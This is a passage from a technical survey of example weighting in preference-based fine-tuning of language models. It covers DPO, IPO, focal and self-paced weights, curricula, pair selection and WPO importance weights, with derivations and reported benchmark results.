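| 10 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 62.0 | 15.6 |

The gaps grow without limit in all three columns, so the weight and β affect only how fast they grow. Early on, a weight of 5 makes the gap nearly five times as large. Later, e^u outgrows every other term, so u is close to log(wt) and the two margins differ by about log 5, or 1.61. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio gaps then differ by 16. This has little effect on what the model writes, because both policies have practically stopped producing the loser by then.

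The last column helps explain why researchers describe β in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues raise it to make updates more cautious, while *SP^2DPO* raises it to enforce a preference more strongly. In this example, the larger β moves the policy further than the smaller one until the gap reaches about 7.6, and less after that, so each description fits part of the run. With the Adam optimizer, raising β for every pair loses most of its early boost because Adam largely cancels the gradient's overall scale. Raising β for only some pairs still boosts them relative to the rest.

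Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on single verdicts also has an infinite optimum. In practice, regularization keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty can balance them during reinforcement learning. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) makes the same point. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the problem as an unbounded implicit reward that can dominate the KL term.

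But the protection depends on the weights. If the reward model's margin follows the same equation and training stops at t = 10, the reward difference is 2.18 for a pair with weight 1 and 3.85 for a pair with weight 5. Reinforcement learning with the same β then pushes the policy 1.8 times as far on the pair with weight 5. A weight that would have no effect on a fully trained reward model can therefore weaken the KL penalty when training stops early.

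### A loss with a finite target

IPO, the squared loss mentioned earlier, is Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' answer to the infinite margin. It maximizes the chance of beating a sampled alternative, minus the KL penalty. This chance cannot exceed 1, whereas the log-odds in the DPO objective can grow without limit. With a weight, the loss on a single verdict is

w · (h − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, whether the weight is 1 or 100. The gap approaches this target exponentially, at a rate proportional to the weight. If the reference policy produces the two responses equally often, the trained policy produces the preferred one 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. In the experiment with three responses, IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

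Weights still matter when several pairs share responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with one verdict. At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5 for all three pairs, but the gap on A–C must equal the sum of the other two. With equal weights, the best compromise is 3.3 on A–B and B–C and 6.7 on A–C. A weight of 5 on A–C changes these gaps to 2.7 and 5.5. The weight changes the optimum even though the policy is fully flexible and the weight does not depend on the label. Chen and colleagues give an exact formula for the IPO policy that shows the same dependence in general form, as it includes the distribution from which the alternatives are drawn.

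A finite gap also does not guarantee a small KL distance. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO and DPO control the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference policy writes three responses equally often and the data compare only the first two. A policy that writes the first response 66% of the time and one that writes it 1% of the time can both have a gap of 5, because the third response can take up the remaining probability. Weighting the pair more heavily would not favour either policy.

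IPO's finite target has not consistently produced better chat models than DPO. In results that Lee and colleagues collected, IPO scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with the Llama model, compared with 40.3 for DPO. But IPO did better than DPO in Wu and colleagues' dialogue experiments.

### The fading of importance weights

Researchers first noticed in image classifiers that weights can lose their effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weight ratios between the two classes from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of networks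 that differed only in their random starting point. Fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases produced the same pattern.

These weights depended on the class label the network had to predict, so they resemble a preference weight that depends on which response won. If a model can fit every recorded verdict, long training can gradually remove the effect of label-dependent weights too.

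The explanation comes from earlier theory about separable data, where a model can classify every training example correctly. With a logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model then grow forever, but the boundary they define settles where the margin to the closest examples is widest. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, so weighting them does not change it.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extended this theory to weighted losses. They proved that weights do not change the final direction for linear models and separable data. They bounded the remaining error by a quantity that depends on the weights and shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the bound reached at step 1,000 would take until step 1,000,000. When a linear model cannot separate the data, the weights permanently affect the part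 of the solution that has to compromise between conflicting examples.

L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restores some of the effect of weighting examples because it stops the parameters from growing forever. In the single-pair example, adding 0.05 · u² to the weighted loss gives it a finite minimum, at a margin of 1.63 with weight 1 and 2.82 with weight 5. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They objected that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the L2 penalty, and nobody knows which strength gives the intended effect.

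*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the image experiment with ratios up to 128:1. The weights' effect disappeared by about epoch 230. L2 regularization again restored part of it and dropout again did not, but L2 regularization helped only when the training data contained equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one class had up to 16 times as many images as the other, weights did not correct the imbalance, with or without L2 regularization.

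### What this means for short runs

Preference training usually lasts one to three epochs (Wu and colleagues used one), far fewer than in the image experiments, so example weights should still have a large effect when training stops. The number of epochs is only a rough guide, though, because a large pretrained model can learn a new example in far fewer passes than a small network trained from random parameters.

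In a short run on single verdicts, a label-independent weight works like extra training time. At a training time of 100 in the table, the pair with weight 5 has a gap of 15.0 and the pair with weight 1 has a gap of 4.4, although neither weight changes the optimum. Weighting can therefore increase the KL distance on the prompts it emphasizes, and a developer may notice this long before the optimum has any visible effect.

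For features that many pairs share, such as length, the formula for the optimal margin remains a reasonable guide. With more epochs, the model can memorize which response was preferred in each pair, and training becomes more like the setting in which Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights faded. The same weight could therefore have different effects after one epoch and after ten.

Researchers have measured KL distance at different values of β, but none of the experiments described here varied a loss weight and measured the resulting distance. Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on dialogue data with β between 0.01 and 0.5 and compared win rates with KL distances. Their method reached a higher best win rate than DPO, and it achieved better results at the same KL distance than a method that updates the reference policy during training.

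A similar test would work for weights. A developer could train weighted and unweighted models at several values of β, sample responses from each, and average log(π/π_ref) over those responses to estimate the KL distance. Comparing win rates at equal KL distances would show whether the weights help by favoring better pairs or just by moving the model away from the reference policy faster. If the weighted model wins only because it has moved farther, a smaller β or a longer unweighted run might have worked as well.

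## What happens when the weights change during training?

With fixed weights, the optimal margin on a pair is log(q/(1 − q)) + log(w+/w−). Many methods instead compute each weight from the policy's margin or loss, so the weights and the optimal margin change as the policy learns. If training converges, it converges to a margin that satisfies the formula with the weights computed at that margin.

### The loss behind a detached weight

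Most implementations detach such a weight, treating it as a constant at every step. Let u be the winner's margin over the loser and w(u) the weight. The slope that the optimizer sees is

L′(u) = −w(u) · σ(−u).

The right side depends only on u, so it is the slope of some function L, which we can find by integrating. Training with a detached weight therefore follows the exact gradient of L, which differs from the loss written in the code.

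Now let u be the first response's margin over the second. A win for the first response has weight w(u) and a win for the second has weight w(−u). The average slope is zero when

u = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(w(u)/w(−u)).

This is the earlier formula with u on both sides, and it applies only when the weight depends on the margin alone. The policy-probability weights of Zhou and colleagues also depend on how likely both responses are, and in general no single loss has the gradients they produce.

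### Favoring misranked or well-ranked pairs

Suppose a developer wants the model to concentrate on pairs it gets wrong and sets w(u) = σ(−u)^g, with g above zero. The weight is near 1 when the policy strongly favors the loser and near 0 when it strongly favors the winner. Because σ(u)/σ(−u) = e^u, the log of w(u)/w(−u) is −g · u, and the equation becomes

u = log(q/(1 − q)) / (1 + g).

Every margin shrinks by a factor of 1 + g. The log-ratio gap is u/β, so the optimum is the one that ordinary DPO reaches with β multiplied by 1 + g. For a pair with q = 0.8 and g = 2, the margin falls from 1.39 to 0.46, and the policy's predicted rate falls from 80% to about 61%. At β = 0.1, ordinary DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds on this pair by about a million, and the weighted version multiplies them by about 100. The extra weight on misranked pairs therefore leaves the policy closer to where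 it started. This happens because, as the margin grows, the 20% of verdicts that went the other way become the misranked ones, and their weight rises until they balance the majority.

The opposite weight, σ(u)^g, favors pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The same steps give

u = log(q/(1 − q)) / (1 − g),

provided that g is below 1. The effect is to multiply β by 1 − g. With g = 0.5, the 80% preference becomes 94%.

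At g = 1 the equation has no solution unless the annotators are evenly split. The slope is −σ(u)σ(−u), which is the slope of −σ(u), so training maximizes the average probability of the recorded verdicts. On a pair with q = 0.8, that average is 0.2 + 0.6 · σ(u), which keeps rising as u grows. Even a 51% majority therefore pushes the policy towards certainty on its pair. As shown earlier, a frozen judge with the same reward as the annotators would only double the margin, but here the policy supplies the weights, and its confidence grows with every step.

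Above g = 1, the solution becomes a tipping point. With q = 0.8 and g = 2, it lies at a margin of −1.39. A pair whose margin starts at zero moves towards the majority verdict, but if training on other pairs has pushed its margin below −1.39, the margin keeps falling, towards the minority verdict.

| Detached weight | Loss that training minimizes | Predicted rate when q = 0.8 | Equivalent change to β |
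|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −log σ(u) | 80% | none |
| σ(−u) | −log σ(u) − σ(−u) | 67% | × 2 |
| σ(−u)² | −log σ(u) − σ(−u) − σ(−u)²/2 | 61% | × 3 |
| σ(u)^0.5 | 2 − 2 · σ(u)^0.5 | 94% | × 0.5 |
| σ(u) | 1 − σ(u) | approaches 100% | no finite optimum |
| σ(u) · σ(−u) | σ(−u)²/2 | 80% | none |

The weight in the last row is symmetric, meaning that w(u) = w(−u). Any positive symmetric weight is label-independent, so it preserves the optimum for a pair considered separately. This one emphasizes pairs whose predicted rate is near one half, and it replaces the logistic loss with the squared error of that rate.

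Training logs can be misleading here because they normally show the weight times the logistic loss, which is not the quantity that training reduces. Suppose the weight is σ(u) and the policy's probability p for a misranked pair's label rises from 10% to 30%. The logged value, −p · log p, rises from 0.23 to 0.36, while the real objective, 1 − p, falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

When a pair has only one verdict, all of these losses keep increasing its margin without limit, but at different speeds. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO reached a log-ratio gap of 46 after a training time of 10,000. Over the same time, the gap reaches 22 with a weight of σ(−u)², scaled to start at 1, and 52 with a weight of σ(u), scaled the same way. Weights that favor misranked pairs therefore slow the policy's movement even where no finite optimum exists, while weights that favor well-ranked pairs speed it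 up only a little.

### When the gradient passes through the weight

If the code does not detach the weight, the optimizer can also lower the loss by changing the weight. The best-known example is the focal loss, which researchers developed for detecting objects in images. With p = σ(u), it is

−(1 − p)^γ · log p.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-DPO*, derive its gradient for a preference pair. The pull on the margin is

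(1 − p)^γ · [(1 − p) − γ · p · log p].

The second term in the brackets comes from differentiating the weight. It is positive because log p is negative, so the gradient is larger than with a detached weight. The optimum also moves slightly. For q = 0.8 and γ = 2, the predicted rate is 63% instead of 61%.

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that this distortion occurs for every γ above zero. The focal loss is therefore not strictly proper (a strictly proper loss is minimized only by the true probabilities). This is tolerable in an image classifier that still ranks the classes correctly, but in DPO the size of the margin also matters because it determines how far the policy moves from the reference.

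Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, turn the idea around. They start from an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model ranked wrongly before training, although its gradient emphasizes them. Their loss gives such pairs less weight:

−p^γ · log p, with γ = 0.05.

If the weight p^γ is not detached, differentiating the loss −p^γ · log p gives a pull of p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ · log p). Detaching the weight would remove the last factor, which becomes negative when log p is below −1/γ and makes the loss push a misranked pair further from its label. At γ = 0.05 this needs a margin of about −20, which is of no practical concern, but at γ = 1 it happens whenever p is below about 37%.

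With the published setting, the change from DPO is small. The pull peaks at a margin of about −2.2, so the loss still emphasizes misranked pairs. A pair at −2.2 gets 7 times the pull of a pair at +2.2, compared with 9 times in DPO. For q = 0.8, the optimal predicted rate is 82%, about what DPO would reach with β reduced by a tenth.

The reported gains look large for a ten percent change in β. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 54.7 with FocalPO and 48.2 with DPO, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 22.5 with FocalPO and 20.6 with DPO. SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses average log-probabilities and no reference policy, scored 53.7 on Llama and 21.5 on Mistral. Some of the 6.5-point Llama gain may come from differences between runs or from the learning rate, which the researchers tuned separately for each method.

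They also found that a loss emphasizing misranked pairs did worse than DPO, while one emphasizing correctly ranked pairs did better. But the first loss used (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1, and the second used p^γ with γ = 0.05. On a pair with q = 0.8, the first has the same optimum as multiplying β by about 1.8, and the second as multiplying it by 0.9. The experiment therefore compares a strong change in one direction with a very mild change in the other.

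### Self-paced learning

Computer vision researchers studied weights of this kind long before DPO. Self-paced learning alternates between computing weights from the current losses, with lower weights for higher losses, and retraining the model on the weighted data. A parameter λ, called the age, sets how large a loss can be before the example loses its influence. λ usually increases over time so that harder examples come in later.

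Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, proved that this procedure minimizes a hidden loss. If v(ℓ) is the weight of an example with loss ℓ, the hidden loss is the integral of the weight function:

F(ℓ) = ∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to ℓ.

The weight falls as the loss rises, so F is concave and never lies above any of its tangent lines. The tangent at the current loss ℓ₀ is F(ℓ₀) + v(ℓ₀) · (ℓ − ℓ₀), which is the weighted loss plus a constant. Retraining lowers the tangent from its starting value of F(ℓ₀), and F is never above the tangent, so the hidden loss cannot rise. Unlike the gradient argument above, this proof holds however long each round of retraining lasts.

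The guarantee fails for weights that rise with the loss, because F then curves upwards and lies above its tangents. Suppose a developer uses σ(−u)² on the pair with q = 0.8 but updates the weights only after each full round of training. The optimal margin for each round is 1.39 minus twice the previous margin. Starting from zero, the margin goes to 1.39, −1.39, 4.16 and −6.93, and the swings keep growing. If the weights are updated at every small step instead, the margin moves smoothly to 0.46. With σ(u)^0.5, the margin converges even when the weights are updated only after full rounds, going to 1.39, 2.08 and 2.43 as it approaches 2.77.

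**Hard selection.** The simplest self-paced rule keeps an example if its loss is below λ and drops it otherwise. Integrating this weight gives

F(ℓ) = min(ℓ, λ),

which is the original loss with a cap. An example above the cap has no gradient. Meng, Zhao and Jiang use this to explain why self-paced learning resists badly wrong labels.

Applied to preference pairs, the cap also removes sincere minority verdicts. With λ = 1, it excludes any verdict to which the policy gives a probability below e^(−1), or 37%. If 80% of judges prefer the first response, training begins like ordinary DPO, but once the predicted rate passes 63%, only the majority verdicts remain and the margin grows without limit. A 60:40 pair never reaches that threshold, so its predicted rate settles at 60%. The cap therefore treats clear majorities as unanimous but doesn't affect close pairs. In DPO, every pair starts with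 a loss of 0.693, so any λ below that excludes the entire dataset.

A softer, linear rule with weight 1 − ℓ/λ gives the hidden loss ℓ − ℓ²/(2λ), which levels off at a value of λ/2. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (Ma, Liu and Meng, 2017) includes another soft rule, the exponential weight e^(−ℓ/λ), as an example. For a preference pair, ℓ is −log σ(u), so the exponential weight equals σ(u)^(1/λ). This is the weight on well-ranked pairs from the previous table, with g = 1/λ. An age λ of 2 halves the effective β, an age of 10 reduces it by a tenth, and an age of 1 or less leaves no finite optimum.

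Meng, Zhao and Jiang showed only that the hidden loss never rises. Ma and colleagues later showed that any point where the parameters settle is a critical point of that loss, meaning its slope there is zero.

 

The theorem holds even if retraining is imperfect, as long as the errors add up to a finite total. It also requires the weight to change continuously with the loss, so it does not cover hard selection, where the weight jumps from 1 to 0. In *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) show that a hidden objective also exists when a developer restricts the weights in self-paced training, for example by requiring that one example never count for less than another.

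As λ grows, the hidden loss turns back into the original one. A run that raises λ until every example has full weight, and then trains for long enough, has the ordinary optimum. Meng, Zhao and Jiang stopped raising λ before that point, after about 100 iterations, when they trained detectors for 239 concepts on videos with unreliable labels. Plain self-paced learning had a mean average precision of 0.414, below the 0.469 of ordinary training on all the videos. It reached 0.533 only after the researchers added outside information about which groups of videos had trustworthy labels.

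### Weights from the policy's margin and the answers' length

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, bring a self-paced weight into DPO and combine it with a length weight. Their detached weight is

σ(u)^α · σ(λ · (loser's length − winner's length))^(1 − α),

where λ now sets the strength of the length weight. The equation for the optimum has a simple solution:

u = log(q/(1 − q)) / (1 − α) − λ · (length of y_1 − length of y_2).

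The policy therefore learns the annotators' reward divided by 1 − α, minus λ for each token. Xu, Zhang and colleagues chose a weight because they expected Park and colleagues' length term to cause optimization problems, but at the optimum the weight and the length term impose the same kind of penalty. Raising α enlarges the reward and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty matters less.

The formula also fits their ablation results. With the margin weight alone, scores stayed above DPO's, but answers grew longer as α increased. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between the reward margin and the difference in length. A lower effective β would also make answers longer, since it moves the policy further towards everything the annotators favor, including long answers. With the length weight alone, answers were more than 20% shorter than DPO's.

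The full method raised a Mistral model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1 with DPO to 23.8, and shortened its average answer from 1,719 to 1,557 tokens. The policy-probability weights of Zhou and colleagues scored 23.5. On the GSM8K mathematics test, the weighted model answered 30.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.1% for DPO and 42.6% before preference training.

*Uni-DPO* combines a quality weight with a performance weight. The quality weight, σ(η · (S_w − S_l)), increases the influence of pairs with a larger gap between an outside judge's scores for the winner and the loser. The performance weight, a focal weight with γ = 3, reduces the influence of pairs that the policy already ranks well. The method also adds a supervised term for good winners that have become less likely under the policy than under the reference policy.

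The plain focal weight made training unstable. Peng and colleagues blame the comparison with the reference policy, which demands a still larger margin on pairs where the reference already favors the winner. They replaced it with a fixed threshold and divided log-probabilities by length. Their ablations on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models show how much each part contributes to the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score:

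| Version | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 23.8 | 47.2 |
| No quality weight | 19.7 | 44.7 |
| No performance weight | 22.1 | 44.2 |
| No supervised term | 22.4 | 46.2 |
| No length normalization | 5.2 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 15.5 | 43.7 |

Each weight is worth about two to four points. On the base model, length normalization matters far more than either of them.

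Peng and colleagues also argue that the performance weight prevents overfitting. With the quality weight alone, the loss on held-out pairs fell and then rose, and with both weights it kept falling. But the second loss is about a third of the first, which suggests that each held-out loss includes the weights used in training. A focal weight shrinks the loss on well-ranked pairs, so the two curves may not be comparable. Comparing both models on the unweighted loss would show whether the performance weight prevents overfitting.

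### Curricula

A curriculum orders the training data, usually from easy to hard. This amounts to a time-dependent weight that is zero for each pair until the pair enters training. If the difficulty score doesn't depend on which response won, the weight is label-independent at every moment, unlike self-paced weights.

Most later work builds on the design of Curri-DPO. As *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes it, a judge ranks four responses to each prompt from R1, the best, to R4. Pairing R1 with R4 gives an easy pair, with R3 a medium one, and with R2 a hard one. Training moves from the easy pairs to the hard ones, and after each stage the current policy becomes the new reference policy. The safety paper also updates the reference in stages, but it places all pairs on a single, model-dependent scale of difficulty because Curri-DPO's ranks don't show whether one prompt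 is harder than another.

*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) uses a similar order to train image generators. A reward model ranks the images for a prompt, and training begins with the pairs that are furthest apart in the ranking.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider the difficulty of the prompt as well as that of the pair. For the prompt, they sample several responses and measure how much the responses vary in perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For the pair, they use the absolute gap between a judge's scores for the two responses. The two measures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 on UltraFeedback. A standard DPO model's win rate was 22.2 points higher on simple prompts with clear preferences than on complex prompts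 with close ones. One version of their method follows a fixed path through a three-by-three grid of difficulty, and in another the path depends on the model's progress. They report the best overall results for the second version.

They argue on theoretical grounds that a curriculum should control two sources of gradient noise. They say that the margins of close pairs fluctuate around zero and make DPO's built-in factor σ(−u) vary between nearly 0 and nearly 1. This is doubtful, because the factor stays close to one half when the margin is close to zero, and the margin has to range from −2.2 to 2.2 before the factor varies between 0.1 and 0.9. Their measurements support the claim about prompts better, since gradient variance was about three times as high on the most complex third of prompts as on the simplest third.

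If a curriculum starts with easier pairs and adds harder ones until every pair has equal weight, and the reference policy stays fixed, training ends with the ordinary DPO loss. The optimum is therefore the same as in ordinary DPO, but the order of the pairs can still affect the result if training stops early or reaches a different local minimum.

Three common features break this condition.

- **Replacing pairs instead of adding them.** A schedule that ends on hard pairs alone gives all other pairs a final weight of zero. Long training on the last stage would approach that stage's optimum, whatever came before it.
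- **A falling learning rate.** If each pair appears once and the learning rate falls steadily to zero, the first tenth of the run has an average rate 19 times that of the last tenth. Sorting from easy to hard then gives the easiest pairs far more influence than the hardest, although every nominal weight is 1.
- **A moving reference.** If each of three stages learned the whole reward, the policy would end at π_ref · exp(3r/β), up to normalization, which is what a single stage would reach with a third of the β. Curri-DPO trains each stage on different pairs, so this applies mainly to features that all of them share, such as length.

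Li, Geng and colleagues also update the reference policy whenever the policy drifts too far from it. Gains from such methods may therefore come from a weaker KL penalty as well as from the order of the pairs. A control run could shuffle the pairs but update the reference at the same points.

### Selecting pairs with a small reward gap

Selection gives most pairs a weight of zero throughout training. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards. They compute the gap with a model already trained with DPO, then train other models on the selected pairs.

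The paper justifies this by claiming that the gradient is largest when the gap is zero. But the factor σ(−u) in the gradient keeps rising as the gap becomes negative, as the paper's own limits show. The gradient is also computed for the selecting model, whereas every pair starts with the same factor of one half for the model that will be trained.

More importantly, according to a footnote, the ranking uses the signed gap, not its absolute value. The pairs with the most negative gaps come first, which are those where the selecting model's scores most strongly contradict the label. If its scores contradict more than 10% of the labels, the selected set contains only pairs with contradicted labels. The selection therefore fails the label-swap test, and in principle, training on the selected pairs pushes a model toward the opposite of the selecting model's ranking.

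The trained models nevertheless did well. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after DPO:

| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Selected pairs score about one point higher than a random sample of the same size. A random tenth of the data scores within 1.3 points of the full dataset on every dataset and beats it on Skywork, so much of the method's efficiency comes from these datasets having more pairs than training requires. Reward models trained on the selected pairs were also less accurate at reasoning than those trained on the full data. This happened on all four datasets, and on Skywork accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

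In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose pairs by how much a training step on each pair should improve an outside score. They argue that selection is part of the optimization rather than a step before it.

### Hard pairs or easy pairs?

These results seem to contradict each other. *FocalPO* and *MWPO* reduce the influence of misranked pairs, while *Uni-DPO* increases it and Qi and colleagues train almost entirely on such pairs. All four methods improve on DPO.

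Part of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "hard". A pair can be hard because a judge scored the responses almost equally, because the policy ranks them wrongly, or because the prompt is complex. Peng and colleagues measured the first two on the same data and found a rank correlation of about 0.07. A method that favors large judge gaps and one that favors misranked pairs can therefore both be right. *Uni-DPO* favors both.

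The training loss matters as well. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps pairs with close ratings, which are commonly filtered out, but trains on them with a supervised loss. This loss trains the model to imitate the preferred answer without pushing down the rejected one. This is a plausible use for such pairs because when two answers are about equally good, the label is close to random, but either answer may be worth imitating, so a wrong label does little harm.

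For weights based on the policy's own margin, the effective β offers another explanation. Emphasizing misranked pairs acts like raising β, and emphasizing well-ranked pairs acts like lowering it, so which one helps should depend on the β the experiment started with. If DPO is already moving too far from the reference policy, a focal weight, which emphasizes misranked pairs, will look like a remedy for overfitting. If β is too high, emphasizing well-ranked pairs will look like a better way to learn. Both findings could then be true even if neither kind of pair is more informative.

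The best weighting for misranked pairs could also depend on how many labels are wrong. When the labels are clean, misranked pairs are examples the model has yet to learn. But a good model will rank a mislabeled pair opposite to its label, so in noisy data many of the misranked pairs are labeling errors.

To separate these explanations, a developer could train with the weights σ(−u)^0.5 and σ(u)^0.5, which are equally strong in opposite directions, and compare the results with unweighted DPO at 1.5 and 0.5 times the original β, respectively. Each weighted run would have the same optimum as its unweighted counterpart on each pair taken separately. If a weighted run did better than its counterpart, that would be evidence that the emphasis itself helps. Repeating the test with some labels deliberately reversed would show how much the answer depends on label noise.

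## Can importance weights make old comparisons stand in for fresh ones?

Preference data go out of date during training. Judges compare responses that an earlier model wrote, and the policy becomes less likely to produce those responses as it changes. Collecting new comparisons would solve this, but it takes time and money. Importance weights are a cheaper substitute. They give more influence to the stored pairs that the current policy is still likely to produce.

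### The correction and when it matters

Suppose we want the average of some quantity f under a distribution P but have only samples from another distribution Q. Then

average of f under P = average of (P/Q) · f under Q,

because an outcome that Q produces with probability Q and that carries weight P/Q contributes Q · (P/Q) = P. The identity requires that Q can produce everything P can.

For example, if an old model wrote formal answers 90% of the time and informal ones 10%, and the new policy writes each kind half the time, a stored formal answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and an informal one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Among 100 stored answers, the 90 formal ones have a total weight of 50, and so do the 10 informal ones.

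A preference pair needs one ratio for each response. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the weight by writing out the probability of a record, which is the probability of the prompt, times that of each response, times that of the verdict. Only the response probabilities depend on the policy, so the rest cancels:

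w = [π(y_w)/π_old(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/π_old(y_l)].

A true importance weight is a product of one factor for each response, so it is the same whichever response won. Using it therefore doesn't move the optimum of a model that can match every preference rate, even if the weights change with the policy.

The main argument for importance weights is that the reward model may be misspecified, meaning it can't fit all human preferences. Ackermann and colleagues study separate reward models, whose scores often keep rising during reinforcement learning while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. They attribute this to the policy's answers changing during training. When a reward model is misspecified, the version that best fits the old model's answers is generally not the one that best fits the new policy's. Importance weights shift the reward model's errors towards answers that the policy no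 longer produces.

### Weighted Preference Optimization

Zhou and colleagues derive the weights in Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) from an imagined procedure. It picks a prompt from the dataset, and the current policy writes two responses. If the dataset contains exactly that pair, the procedure attaches the stored preference label. Otherwise, it discards the pair. After many repetitions, it applies ordinary DPO to the pairs that remain.

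Nobody could run this procedure, because the policy would almost never generate a stored pair. If the two responses have log-probabilities of −40 and −38, for example, the policy would generate both in fewer than one of every 10^33 attempts. But each stored pair would appear in proportion to π(y_w) · π(y_l), which is easy to compute, and multiplying the pair's loss by this product has the same effect as running the procedure. The weight is detached from the gradient, so each training step treats the imagined dataset as fixed.

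The raw product varies too much to use as a weight. If two 200-token responses have log-probabilities of −100 and −120, the policy is about 485 million times as likely to write the first as the second. With differences this large, a few pairs would get nearly all the weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is 0.61 for the first response and 0.55 for the second.

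Even with length normalization, text that the policy wrote can get a low weight, because each token has a low probability wherever many would be reasonable. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by "aligning" the weights. Greedy alignment divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at the same position. Sampled alignment divides it by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens, which is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. If a thousand tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.001 and the sum of squares is also 0.001, so sampled alignment gives each a value of 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.82 and the aligned values are 1.10 and 0.12. For a Mistral model, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 22.0 without alignment, 23.0 with greedy alignment and 24.4 with sampled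 alignment.

Zhou and colleagues also tested weights that use only the winner's or only the loser's probability, but these fail the label-swap test. Weighting by the winner alone adds the logarithm of a response's weight to its reward. If two responses have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, the margin shifts by log 1.2 = 0.18 towards the response that already has the higher weight under the policy. At β = 0.1, that multiplies its odds over the other response by about 6. Weighting by the loser alone shifts the margin by the same amount in the other direction.

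### Does the weight give the on-policy average?

For a given set of distinct stored pairs, weighting each pair by π(y_w) · π(y_l) reproduces the imagined procedure exactly. But the procedure can only return pairs that the old model generated, so the result still depends on what that model tended to generate.

In the example of formal and informal answers, suppose that each style has a million equally likely wordings. The new policy writes each style half the time, so every stored answer has the same probability under it and gets the same weight. Formal answers therefore still make up 90% of the weighted data, although the new policy writes them only 50% of the time. If the policy hasn't changed since it wrote the data, no correction is needed, but a formal answer gets nine times the weight of an informal one, which raises the formal share from 90% to almost 99%.

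Dividing by the source model's probability would fix both cases. Ackermann and colleagues make the same criticism and show that WPO's weight gives the on-policy average only if the source model wrote every possible response equally often. They consider that assumption reasonable when the source model's probabilities are unavailable, as they often are for public datasets, which combine responses from many models.

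Length normalization moves the weight further from the true average. A 100-token answer with a log-probability of −50 and a 200-token answer with a log-probability of −100 have the same weight, e^(−0.5), although the policy is e^50 times as likely to write the shorter one. WPO's weight is better described as measuring how typical a response's wording is of the policy. Emphasizing typical responses may still be useful, but the importance-sampling identity doesn't justify it.

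### How well WPO works

Zhou and colleagues averaged their main results over five random seeds. With responses written by other models, WPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3. When the data also included responses from the policy itself, the gain for Llama 3 was smaller, from 44.2% to 45.8%. One would expect this pattern if the weights compensate for outdated responses. Results on other benchmarks were mixed.

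The method also clearly beat DPO in the *MWPO* experiments described earlier. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on summarization and chat. A large reward model stood in for human judges and measured how often the trained models beat reference answers:

| Task and model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% |
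| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% |
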